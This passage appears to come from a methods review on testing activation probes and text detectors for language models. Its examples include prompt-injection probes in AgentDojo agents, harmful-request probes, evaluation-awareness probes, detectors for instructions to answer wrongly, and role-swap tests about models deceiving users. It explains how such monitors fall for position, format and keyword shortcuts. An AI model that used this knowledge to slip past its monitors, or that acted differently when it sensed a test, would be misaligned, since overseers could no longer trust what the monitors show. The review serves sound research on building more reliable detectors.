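Evaluators should report results separately for each position and keep the probe and its threshold fixed. If moving the cue from the beginning to the end lowers the scores of positives and matched negatives by the same amount, the threshold will miss more of the late cues even though the AUROC is unchanged. If only the positive scores fall, dilution or distance is a more likely cause.

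### When position gives away the label

In many datasets, a cue's position is already correlated with the label before anyone moves the cue. This happens easily with agents, which are language models that do tasks by calling tools such as an email client or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained probes to detect such instructions in a vision-language model that was replaying web tasks. For instructions hidden in page text or tool outputs, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only four numbers describing the step and the prompt's length scored 1.000. One of these numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack.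 The perfect score is therefore partly a result of how the test was built.

Comparing attacks with harmless text is more informative. When Li and colleagues inserted harmless text of roughly the same length at the same step, the probes tended to rank it above the attack, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362. For attacks displayed as a banner on the screen, a probe scored 0.998 against clean steps but only 0.489 against banners of scrambled characters in the same place. It scored 0.718 against banners with harmless commands, so it may have used some of the content. Each of these comparisons used only 20 attacks.

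Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended this work to six open models. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. Their probes read the last token of the header that opens the agent's reply, just before each action. They labelled that moment positive if the agent had just read an injected instruction.

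In the standard evaluation, the negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the positives in when they occur and how much the agent has just read, as well as in the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath trained a baseline on seven numbers, four about position in the conversation and three about text length. It reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on new tasks in the applications used for training, and 0.91–0.96 in applications held out of training. The standard probes scored 0.97–1.00. A baseline using only the four position numbers reached 0.80–0.86.

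Kale and Vishwanath then built harmless cases for the same moments as the attacks:

- a clean twin is the same moment in a conversation without the injection;
- a look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, for instance about a meeting;
- a harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

They also tested attacks in plain text, without the usual formatting. They then trained new probes with plain-text attacks among the positive examples, and clean conversations and look-alikes among the negative ones. The table shows the median share of each kind of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

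| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | With matched negatives, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | With matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes detected something about the injections, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But they also flagged most points where an attack might have arrived. Training on matched negatives raised the AUROC to 0.98. The new probes also used a different training recipe, but probes trained with that recipe on the standard data still flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the data.

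Each kind of negative example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to match. With the classifier and layer held fixed, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged in familiar applications from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversations reduced it only to 45%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of the twins flagged. The effect carried over only partly to other formats. In familiar applications, the final probes flagged 49% of harmless notices that appeared in two attack formats for which training had included no look-alikes.

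In new applications, the probes with matched negatives raised few false alarms but missed more plain-text attacks than the standard probes. They missed more partly because their scores were lower overall, since they were better at ranking plain-text attacks above clean twins (a median AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of formatted attacks caught on Gemma-4-31B from 30% to 82%, but lowered it slightly on the two Nemotron models, from 59% to 54% and from 62% to 58%. On Qwen3.5-9B, even the better probe caught only 31%.

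Which probes do better can depend on how the threshold is set. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the probes with matched negatives caught a median 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, against 80% for the standard probes. When they set it using normal outputs from the new application, the standard probes did better, at 87% against 74%. A threshold that strict is already above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides much of the standard probes' weakness.

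Clean twins and look-alikes test whether a probe relies on position or format, but a detector that only counts words can still pass these tests. Kale and Vishwanath trained a TF-IDF classifier on the latest tool output with the same matched negatives. In familiar applications, it flagged only 8% of the twins and 4% of the look-alikes, and still caught 85% of the plain-text attacks. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application, so the account number can help the classifier identify an attack. In new applications, where that clue is missing, the classifier ranked plain-text attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the probes. The probes may score higher because they detect the request's meaning, but they could also be using soft keywords, because the look-alikes and the attacks use different words.

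## Keeping the words and format while changing the meaning

Tests that use paraphrases, held-out phrasing families or moved cues change a text's form but keep its meaning. A detector that flags every text about wrong answers, regardless of who gives them or why, can pass all of these tests. It will flag "Deliberately answer wrongly" in most wordings and at any position, and it won't raise false alarms if the negatives are ordinary questions about volcanoes or French grammar. To expose it, a test needs harmless texts on the same topic, preferably with the same words as the cue.

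A minimal pair is two texts that are as similar as possible in form, only one of which has the property the detector is meant to detect. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar method called contrast sets, in which a dataset's creators make small edits that change the correct labels of test examples. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) had earlier published PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" do.

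### Pairs with identical words

The table gives six minimal pairs for the imagined detector of instructions to answer wrongly. The texts in each pair contain exactly the same words in a different order.

| What changes | Should be flagged | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Answer wrongly and never apologise" | "Apologise and never answer wrongly" |
| Quotation | "Answer wrongly. Count the words in 'Good luck'." | "Good luck. Count the words in 'Answer wrongly'." |
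| Speaker | "I want you to answer wrongly, but my rival wants you to answer correctly" | "I want you to answer correctly, but my rival wants you to answer wrongly" |
| Target | "You should answer wrongly and the actor should answer correctly" | "You should answer correctly and the actor should answer wrongly" |
| Roles | "You must fool the pupil with a wrong answer" | "The pupil must fool you with a wrong answer" |
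| Hypothetical framing | "Answer wrongly and say what would happen if you were to pause" | "Pause and say what would happen if you were to answer wrongly" |

Classifiers that ignore word order, such as those based on word counts or averaged static embeddings, give both texts in a pair the same score, just as they do when a cue moves.

In every row except the one with swapped roles, "wrongly" comes earlier in the text that should be flagged, so a detector that gives more weight to early cues would classify these pairs correctly without using their meaning. The researcher therefore needs a second version of each pair with the order reversed, such as "Never apologise and answer wrongly" and "Never answer wrongly and apologise".

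Results for each kind of change belong in separate rows, because a detector can learn to handle one kind and not another. A detector that has learned that "never" cancels the cue will handle negation but may still flag quotations. As with paraphrases, people who don't know the labels should check the changed texts, especially quotations and changes of speaker, where readers may disagree about what the detector should do.

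### Scoring each pair

The simplest way to evaluate a pair is to check whether the detector scores the positive text higher than its partner. Within-pair accuracy is the share of pairs the detector ranks correctly. As with AUROC, a tie counts as half and chance is 0.5.

A detector can have a high overall AUROC but fail within pairs if the test set also contains easier negatives. Suppose a test set contains 100 minimal pairs and 900 ordinary questions, and the detector only counts the word "wrongly". All 100 positives outscore the ordinary questions, which make up 90% of the negatives, but the detector is at chance against the paired negatives, which make up the other 10%. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, although its within-pair accuracy is 0.5. Even if it scored every paired negative above every positive, its AUROC would be 0.90 as long as the positives still outscored the ordinary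 questions.

A detector can also have perfect within-pair accuracy but a much lower AUROC. Suppose the positive and negative texts in three pairs score 5.1 and 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, and 1.1 and 1.0. The within-pair accuracy is 100%, but a positive outscores a negative in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. The detector responds to the change in meaning, but the subject of the text has a much larger effect on the score.

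No threshold classifies more than one of these three pairs correctly. Researchers should therefore also report how often the detector, at the threshold it will use in practice, flags the positive text but not its partner. A detector that flags everything classifies half of the texts correctly but none of the pairs.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

Wang and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on probes for harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and it correctly classified over 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from single words or short word sequences, scored 84–100%, mostly above 95%.

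The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to recognise harm should classify these rewrites as harmless. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes did so for only 8–37% of them. Changing the type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4b, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network each classified about 23–30% as harmless.

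Next, GPT-4o reworded the harmless rewrites, with instructions to keep their meaning but change the phrasing and sentence structure. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly at each stage. The harmless training data came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Harmful dataset | Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after rewording |
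|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3-4b | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

In the first row, rewording changed the verdict on at least 58% of the texts, although all were harmless before and after. Words such as "bomb" can't explain most of the false alarms on the rewrites, because GPT-4o had removed those words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the phrasing and structure typical of the harmful datasets. The rewording result supports this.

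The rewrites are imperfect minimal pairs, though. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. These phrases are odd English and may share tokens with the harmful originals, which could explain some of the false alarms.

The rewording test also lacks a control. All its texts are harmless, so a probe that flagged nothing would score 100%. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probe still catches them. If it misses them, the recovery to 83–100% shows only that the probe doesn't flag text in GPT-4o's phrasing.

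Wang and colleagues also tested the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and the probes flagged 40–80% of them. The researchers infer that the probes depend on trigger words as well as phrasing. Tsatsos's probes ranked XSTest prompts fairly well, but he had trained them on other XSTest prompts, including harmless ones with alarming words. Wang and colleagues' training data probably contained few such prompts, so training did little to make their probes distinguish them from harmful ones.

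Wang and colleagues published the study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. At the same conference, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reported a similar problem in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. These models often responded to text that resembled an attack, whatever its intent.

### Lost ranking or shifted scores

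The results on harmless rewrites are all accuracies at a fixed threshold, on texts from a single class. They show how often a probe raises a false alarm, but not whether it scores a rewrite below its original. A probe could flag every rewrite and still score each one below its original. Flagging them all would be a serious problem for anyone using the probe at that threshold, but only a failure to score rewrites lower would show that the probe does not respond to the change in meaning.

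The published figures barely constrain how well a probe's scores separate originals from rewrites. On AdvBench, the Gemma-3-4b probe flagged 75.6% of the rewrites. If it flagged 99% of the originals, the AUROC for originals against rewrites could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.99. It is lowest if every flagged rewrite outscores all the originals and highest if every flagged original outscores all the rewrites.

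Wang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on a threshold. They plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most, and the rewrites lay close to the harmful originals. But a probe can use a direction that the plot leaves out because it accounts for little of the variation.

In other cases, accuracies at a threshold do show that a probe no longer reliably ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. When the researchers trained a probe on Gemma-3-27b with the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, it flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 10.2% of the harmless ones in Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. One in ten harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so the AUROC can be at most 0.90 and no change of threshold could restore near-perfect accuracy.

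Later work suggests that unfamiliar data usually cause both problems. When Fomin held HarmBench out of training, his probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B caught 43% of the HarmBench prompts when applied to the last token of the user's message, and 65% when applied at the end of the chat template. David and Fomin also held out HarmBench, using the same model, and report an AUROC of about 0.81 without a suffix. The two studies used different training data, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. A detector may rank harmful prompts better than a 43% catch rate suggests, but an AUROC of 0.81 is still far below the near-perfect scores on familiar data.

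Scores can also shift enough to cause many false alarms even when a detector still generally ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933. A threshold meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

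### Exam questions and chat messages in each other's format

Format is also a problem for probes that detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and users' chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and purpose separately, using four sets of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B.

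The benchmark questions came from three collections of exam and maths questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K), and the chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova created deployment prompts in benchmark format by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The evaluation prompts in conversational format were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

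She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, and the paired probe on all four sets. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | Evaluation | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
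| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications match the format almost perfectly. A shifted threshold can't explain this, because 94.5% of the rewritten deployment prompts scored higher than every conversational evaluation prompt. The AUROC for separating evaluation from deployment in these two sets is therefore at most about 0.055. Results at other layers were nearly identical.

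Devbunova also ruled out prompt length and formal language as explanations. She matched the lengths of the prompts in the standard probe's training sets, and she had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure. The standard probe classified almost none of the rewritten messages as evaluation, so it was responding to the template rather than the formal language. Early versions of the multiple-choice rewrites sometimes included an answer by mistake. Removing those answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

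The intended labels are questionable, however, because they are based on where each prompt came from. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice version of a chat message could reasonably take it for an exam question, and the first line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign of a test. Some of the standard probe's supposed errors may therefore be reasonable classifications. Minimal pairs avoid this problem if people can verify the label from the text alone.

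This also makes the paired probe's perfect score on MuTual suspicious, since the text may not contain enough information to justify it. The probe could have learned to recognise the source datasets instead. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, every conversational evaluation prompt came from MuTual, and every benchmark-format deployment prompt was in DeepSeek's wording. A probe that recognised these sources could classify all four sets. Fomin's dataset classifier showed that activations often reveal a prompt's source. MuTual's first turns were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe.

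A random 80/20 split couldn't reveal any of this, because every source appeared in both the training and test sets. If the split also put a ShareGPT message in one set and its rewritten version in the other, the probe could have been trained on the same content, with the same label, that it was later tested on.

Devbunova also tried both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. Both datasets are benchmarks, so the result is consistent with a paired probe that detects only the benchmarks in its training data. But a harmful request may look the same whether it comes from a benchmark or a user, so the probe may have had nothing to detect. A better test would use conversational evaluations from a source other than MuTual, deployment messages from a source other than ShareGPT, and a different model to do the rewriting.

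Building the probe from minimal pairs keeps clues about a text's source out of the training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task but differed in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Their probe was the direction given by the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair. It separated the honesty benchmark MASK from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models.

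Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate this direction, because the paired prompts share their style and content. The direction could still reflect soft keywords, since words such as "user" and "evaluator" distinguish the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the test prompts also differ in topic, style and length. In Nemotron-49B, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK in the middle layers. This reversed the ranking seen on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which the researchers had used to set the threshold. At least in that model, the direction doesn't consistently separate evaluation from deployment.

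### Swapping who does what

Pairs of texts with swapped roles test whether a detector treats a text as an unordered collection of concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out that a sentence about a model that plans to deceive its user contains the same concepts as one about a user who plans to deceive the model, although only the first describes a deceptive model. They built families of four sentences to study how models represent such differences.

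The table shows one family. The last column gives the natural logarithm of P(doctor)/P(lawyer), where P is the probability that a language model gives to each noun when it is asked who treated someone. A positive value means the model gives "doctor" the higher probability.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor treated the lawyer." | Agent | First | +8.75 |
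| "The lawyer was treated by the doctor." | Agent | Second | +8.37 |
| "The doctor was treated by the lawyer." | Patient | First | −1.00 |
| "The lawyer treated the doctor." | Patient | Second | −2.38 |

Every word occurs equally often in sentences where the doctor acts and in sentences where the doctor is acted on. The doctor also comes first in one sentence of each kind, so neither word counts nor position can reveal the doctor's role. The model answers correctly in all four cases, so it can distinguish the two roles.

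Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT to tell whether a chosen noun was the agent or the patient. They used 2,400 sentences with three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. When the same nouns appeared in training and testing, probes at the last token of the sentence reached an accuracy of 0.975–0.989. When the researchers held out one pair of nouns, accuracy fell to 0.283 in all three models, below the chance level of 0.5.

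The probe's success on familiar nouns shows that the last token's activation contains more than an unordered collection of concepts. But a probe can succeed there by learning a separate fact about each pair, such as what the activation looks like when the doctor acts on the nurse. It need not learn what doctors, teachers and drivers have in common when they are agents.

The reversal on new nouns is harder to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues attribute it to the probing setup, because it occurred in every part of the activations they tested. The labels may be part of the problem. They describe the chosen noun's role, but with an unfamiliar pair, the last token may not show whether that noun is the driver or the passenger. This could explain why the probe doesn't transfer, but not why its accuracy is so far below 0.5.

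Reading the activation at the chosen noun avoids this ambiguity. There, the probes' accuracy on new nouns was 0.594–0.644, which suggests a weak general signal for roles. The probes may have overfitted, since they had only two pairs of nouns to learn from in each round. On Qwen, a probe limited to a small random part of the activation did better than one that used all of it (0.713 against 0.594).

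The study mainly examined monitors that read an activation as a short list of active words. The list has no order, so it may not show who does what. Even on familiar nouns, probes limited to the part of the activation that the list describes reached an accuracy of only 0.573–0.587. Probes on a random part of the same size reached 0.589–0.643, and probes on the part the list leaves out reached 0.949–0.984. A monitor that uses only the list would probably respond similarly to a model planning to deceive a user and a user planning to deceive a model. A probe on the full activation can do better if its training data include negatives with swapped roles.

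A strict test of the imagined detector combines swapped roles with new vocabulary. If the training data include "You must fool the pupil with a wrong answer" and its swapped version, the test could use "You must outwit the examiner with a false reply" and "The examiner must outwit you with a false reply". The label always concerns what "you" must do, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between two nouns.

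## Removing words, surface features or directions

Researchers who suspect that a detector relies on a shortcut can remove the shortcut and check whether the detector still works. In the text, they can delete or mask the words that best predict the label. In the activations that a probe reads, they can subtract the part that a surface feature such as length predicts, or remove a single direction. If the score falls, the detector was using something that was removed, but removal is seldom precise and may have taken out some of the meaning too. If the score doesn't fall, another copy of the shortcut may remain.

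### Deleting predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, whose abstract is on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests probes for malicious intent by removing highly predictive words. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models, and the researchers conclude that the probes rely on surface artefacts rather than "genuine semantic reasoning". The abstract gives no sample sizes and doesn't specify how the researchers chose the words or whether both classes lost the same number.

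The fall is good evidence that the scores depended on the deleted words. It is weaker evidence that the probes did not use meaning, because deletion can change what a text means. Without "deliberately" and "wrongly", "Deliberately answer this short riddle wrongly" becomes "Answer this short riddle", which is a proper request. A detector that had learned meaning would also stop flagging it. The keyword-holdout test avoids this problem by dropping whole examples and leaving the rest unchanged.

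Neither explanation accounts for an AUROC as low as 0.10. If the malicious prompts had lost everything that set them apart, any detector would score both classes alike, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. A value below 0.10 means the detector usually scored harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones, so the shortened prompts must still have differed systematically from the harmless ones.

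A keyword can hide the fact that a detector's other features rank prompts backwards. Suppose a detector adds 3 for "wrongly" and subtracts 1 for "please", because the harmless prompts in its training data were polite. In the test set, the prompts that ask for wrong answers contain both words and score 3 − 1 = 2, while the harmless prompts contain neither and score 0, so the AUROC is 1. Deleting "wrongly" lowers the score of the prompts that ask for wrong answers to −1, and the AUROC falls to 0.

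Deleting words can also create a new difference between the classes. If only the malicious prompts lose words, they become shorter and less grammatical than the harmless ones. Replacing each word with a placeholder keeps the length the same, but a detector can identify the class from the placeholders unless the harmless prompts contain equally many. Training a text-only baseline on the altered prompts would show how well their wording still predicts the class.

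Two controls make a deletion test easier to interpret. One deletes the same number of unpredictive words, and the other replaces the predictive words with synonyms that didn't appear in training. The table shows the expected verdicts if "deliberately" and "wrongly" are the predictive words.

| Version | Text | Exact keywords | Soft keywords | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Deliberately answer this short riddle wrongly" | flag | flag | flag |
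| Predictive words deleted | "Answer this short riddle" | pass | pass | pass |
| Other words deleted | "Deliberately answer this wrongly" | flag | flag | flag |
| Synonyms | "Intentionally answer this short riddle incorrectly" | pass | flag | flag |

The second row doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. The third shows whether deleting words is enough to disrupt the detector, and the fourth distinguishes the exact-keyword explanation from the other two. Prompts that state the instruction twice are also useful. Deleting the same two words from "Deliberately answer wrongly. Every reply must miss the mark" leaves the second sentence intact, so a detector that has learned the intended meaning should still flag the prompt.

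Researchers need pairs of texts with the same words to separate soft keywords from meaning. *The Illusion of Intent* includes such a test, with malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The abstract reports that the test exposed further weaknesses in standard probes, but gives no figures. The paper also proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on such pairs. In a pilot study, this training made the probe substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs. The result would be stronger evidence if the test pairs differed from the training pairs in both phrasing and vocabulary, since Kale and Vishwanath found that each kind of matched negative mainly removed the shortcut it targeted.

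Deleting text that openly states the behaviour, as *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does, is a related test with a different purpose.

### Regressing out source and length

Researchers can also leave the text alone and correct the activations. They fit a regression that predicts each activation vector from surface features of the example, then subtract the prediction:

r = h − ĥ(z)

Here h is the activation, z is the list of surface features, ĥ(z) is the activation predicted from those features, and r is the residual, which is what remains of h after subtracting ĥ(z). A new probe trained on the residuals cannot use anything that depends linearly on those features.

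Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They used 250 problems from each of these benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observations) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). Probes on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. When the researchers regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, almost exactly chance for three equal classes.

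Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely due to format. However, each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so the source and the label were the same variable. Regressing out the source subtracts each benchmark's average activation, which makes the average residual zero in all three classes. When equally large classes have the same average, the best logistic regression has all its weights at zero, so the probe predicts at chance. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so removes slightly less than the full average. Still, accuracy would have fallen to around chance even if the model had represented the three types of reasoning perfectly.

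Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. Regressing out response length could still remove genuine signal, because the model writes its response after the probe has read the prompt, and the type of reasoning may affect how long the response is.

Their study shows that the original 100% can't support a claim about reasoning. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because its labels were identical to the original ones. Their check on the number of options is less convincing. A classifier that used only this number scored 33.3%, which they take to mean that the number reveals the label. But αNLI problems have two options and those in the other two benchmarks have four, so a classifier that used the number properly would recognise every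 αNLI problem and guess correctly on half of the rest, scoring 66.7%. When the researchers kept only the two benchmarks with four options, probes still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options can't explain the whole result.

They give two more arguments that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. Its written reasoning resembled a description of the intended type of reasoning in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Adding the direction from one type to another while the model answered did not have a clearly different effect from adding random directions, but this experiment used at most 15 problems.

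The problem is milder but remains when the label and the surface feature are correlated but not identical. Suppose an activation contains one number, +1 for an instruction to answer wrongly and −1 for a harmless prompt. If 90% of the positives are long and 90% of the negatives are short, the regression predicts 0.8 for long prompts and −0.8 for short ones. A typical, long positive then has a residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a typical, short negative has a residual of −0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4, although the activation never depended on length. Real activations also contain noise, so a gap this small may be hard to detect.

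If length is equally distributed in both classes, the regression predicts 0 for every prompt in this example and removes nothing. The method therefore works best when the researcher has varied the surface feature independently of the label. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested this with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. They regressed surface features out of the scores rather than out of activations. The texts were correct and buggy programs, with or without comments, and automated tests determined which were correct.

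Before the correction, the reward model scored the correct program higher 50.7% of the time when only the buggy one had comments, and 61.5% when only the correct one did. The correction reduced this difference from 10.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and barely changed the margin between correct and buggy programs with the same format. It didn't work reliably on three new styles of comment. It overcorrected the effect of one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

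The results were worse on existing datasets, where nobody had varied the features independently. In several of these settings, the corrected scores agreed better with the labels on examples where surface features pointed to the wrong answer, but less well over the whole dataset. Weon and Kang conclude that removing a correlation with surface features does not by itself make a score more valid.

The researcher also has to fit the regression on only the training examples in each round of cross-validation. If the researcher subtracts class averages from the whole dataset first, the residuals of each class add up to zero. When one positive with a residual of +3 is held out, the residuals of the remaining positives add up to −3. A probe trained on them learns that positives have slightly negative residuals, so it ranks the held-out positive as more like a negative. *PRISM* (2026), which presents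 a set of checks for studies that use probes, found that regressing before the split distorted the results.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear probe assigns scores along one direction in the activations. To remove it, the researcher scales the weight vector to length 1, which gives ŵ, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The original probe now gives every text the same score, b, because w · h′ is always zero. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 regardless of what it had learned, so this result doesn't show whether it had learned meaning or keywords.

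Many researchers instead test whether a language model needs the information by removing the direction while the model is running and measuring how much worse it does its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a large drop nor the absence of one answers this question, because the information is usually still there after the direction is removed.

His simplest example is an activation with two coordinates that both contain the same fact, h = (y, y). A probe that uses the first coordinate fails once someone removes it, leaving (0, y), but a new probe can read y from the second. The language model's performance collapses if it also uses the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it uses the second. In both cases, y is still in the activation.

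Jiang found this redundancy in small models he trained on three formal tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. He removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

To remove the information more thoroughly, he used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a limit. Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so he compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. In the table, a drop of 100% would mean the model performs no better than chance. The numbers of directions and the drops are averages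 over four training runs. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer architecture. The last two models were pretrained on text before he fine-tuned them.

| Task | Model | Directions removed | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Small transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets | Small transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
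| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 89% | 1% |

The bracket results show why the random control matters. These activations have only 128 dimensions, so removing 100 random directions already does great damage.

Removing a single direction reduced the small models' performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, while removing the larger sets reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. The small drop from removing one direction is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't need the information. The difference may be smaller than these figures suggest, because another comparison in the paper gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two models on parity. The exception among the ten combinations was Mamba on parity, where results varied widely between runs. In one run, new probes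 performed at chance after 23 removals, but the model still solved the task.

Jiang's results come from small models and tasks with exact answers. In the two pretrained models, linear probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and nonlinear information may survive even then. *PRISM* found similar persistence in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. It used small neural networks to tell whether a refusal came from a prompt that announced monitoring. After 128 directions were removed, the AUROC was still 0.91 for Llama and 0.89 for Qwen.

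The same caution applies to removing a shortcut. Suppose a researcher removes the direction for the word "wrongly" and trains a new detector that still works. The new detector may be using a second copy of the keyword. To check, the researcher trains another probe to predict from the altered activations whether the prompt contains "wrongly". If the probe can predict this, the activations still contain information about the keyword and the removal has failed. Pradhan and Goley's removal of the direction associated with prompt length needs the same check. Even a successful removal is hard to interpret if "wrongly" occurs only in positive prompts, because the direction for the word may also be the direction for the instruction.

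### Control tasks and a probe's capacity

When a new probe succeeds after a removal, it may have found information that was easy to read, or it may have been flexible enough to memorise a complicated rule. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the same type of probe on arbitrary labels.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's category. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

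On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved tagging accuracy but made the probe much better at memorising words, so the second probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

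Selectivity also depends on the layer. Moving the linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second lowered accuracy slightly, to 96.6%, but raised selectivity to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that probes on that layer rely more on them.

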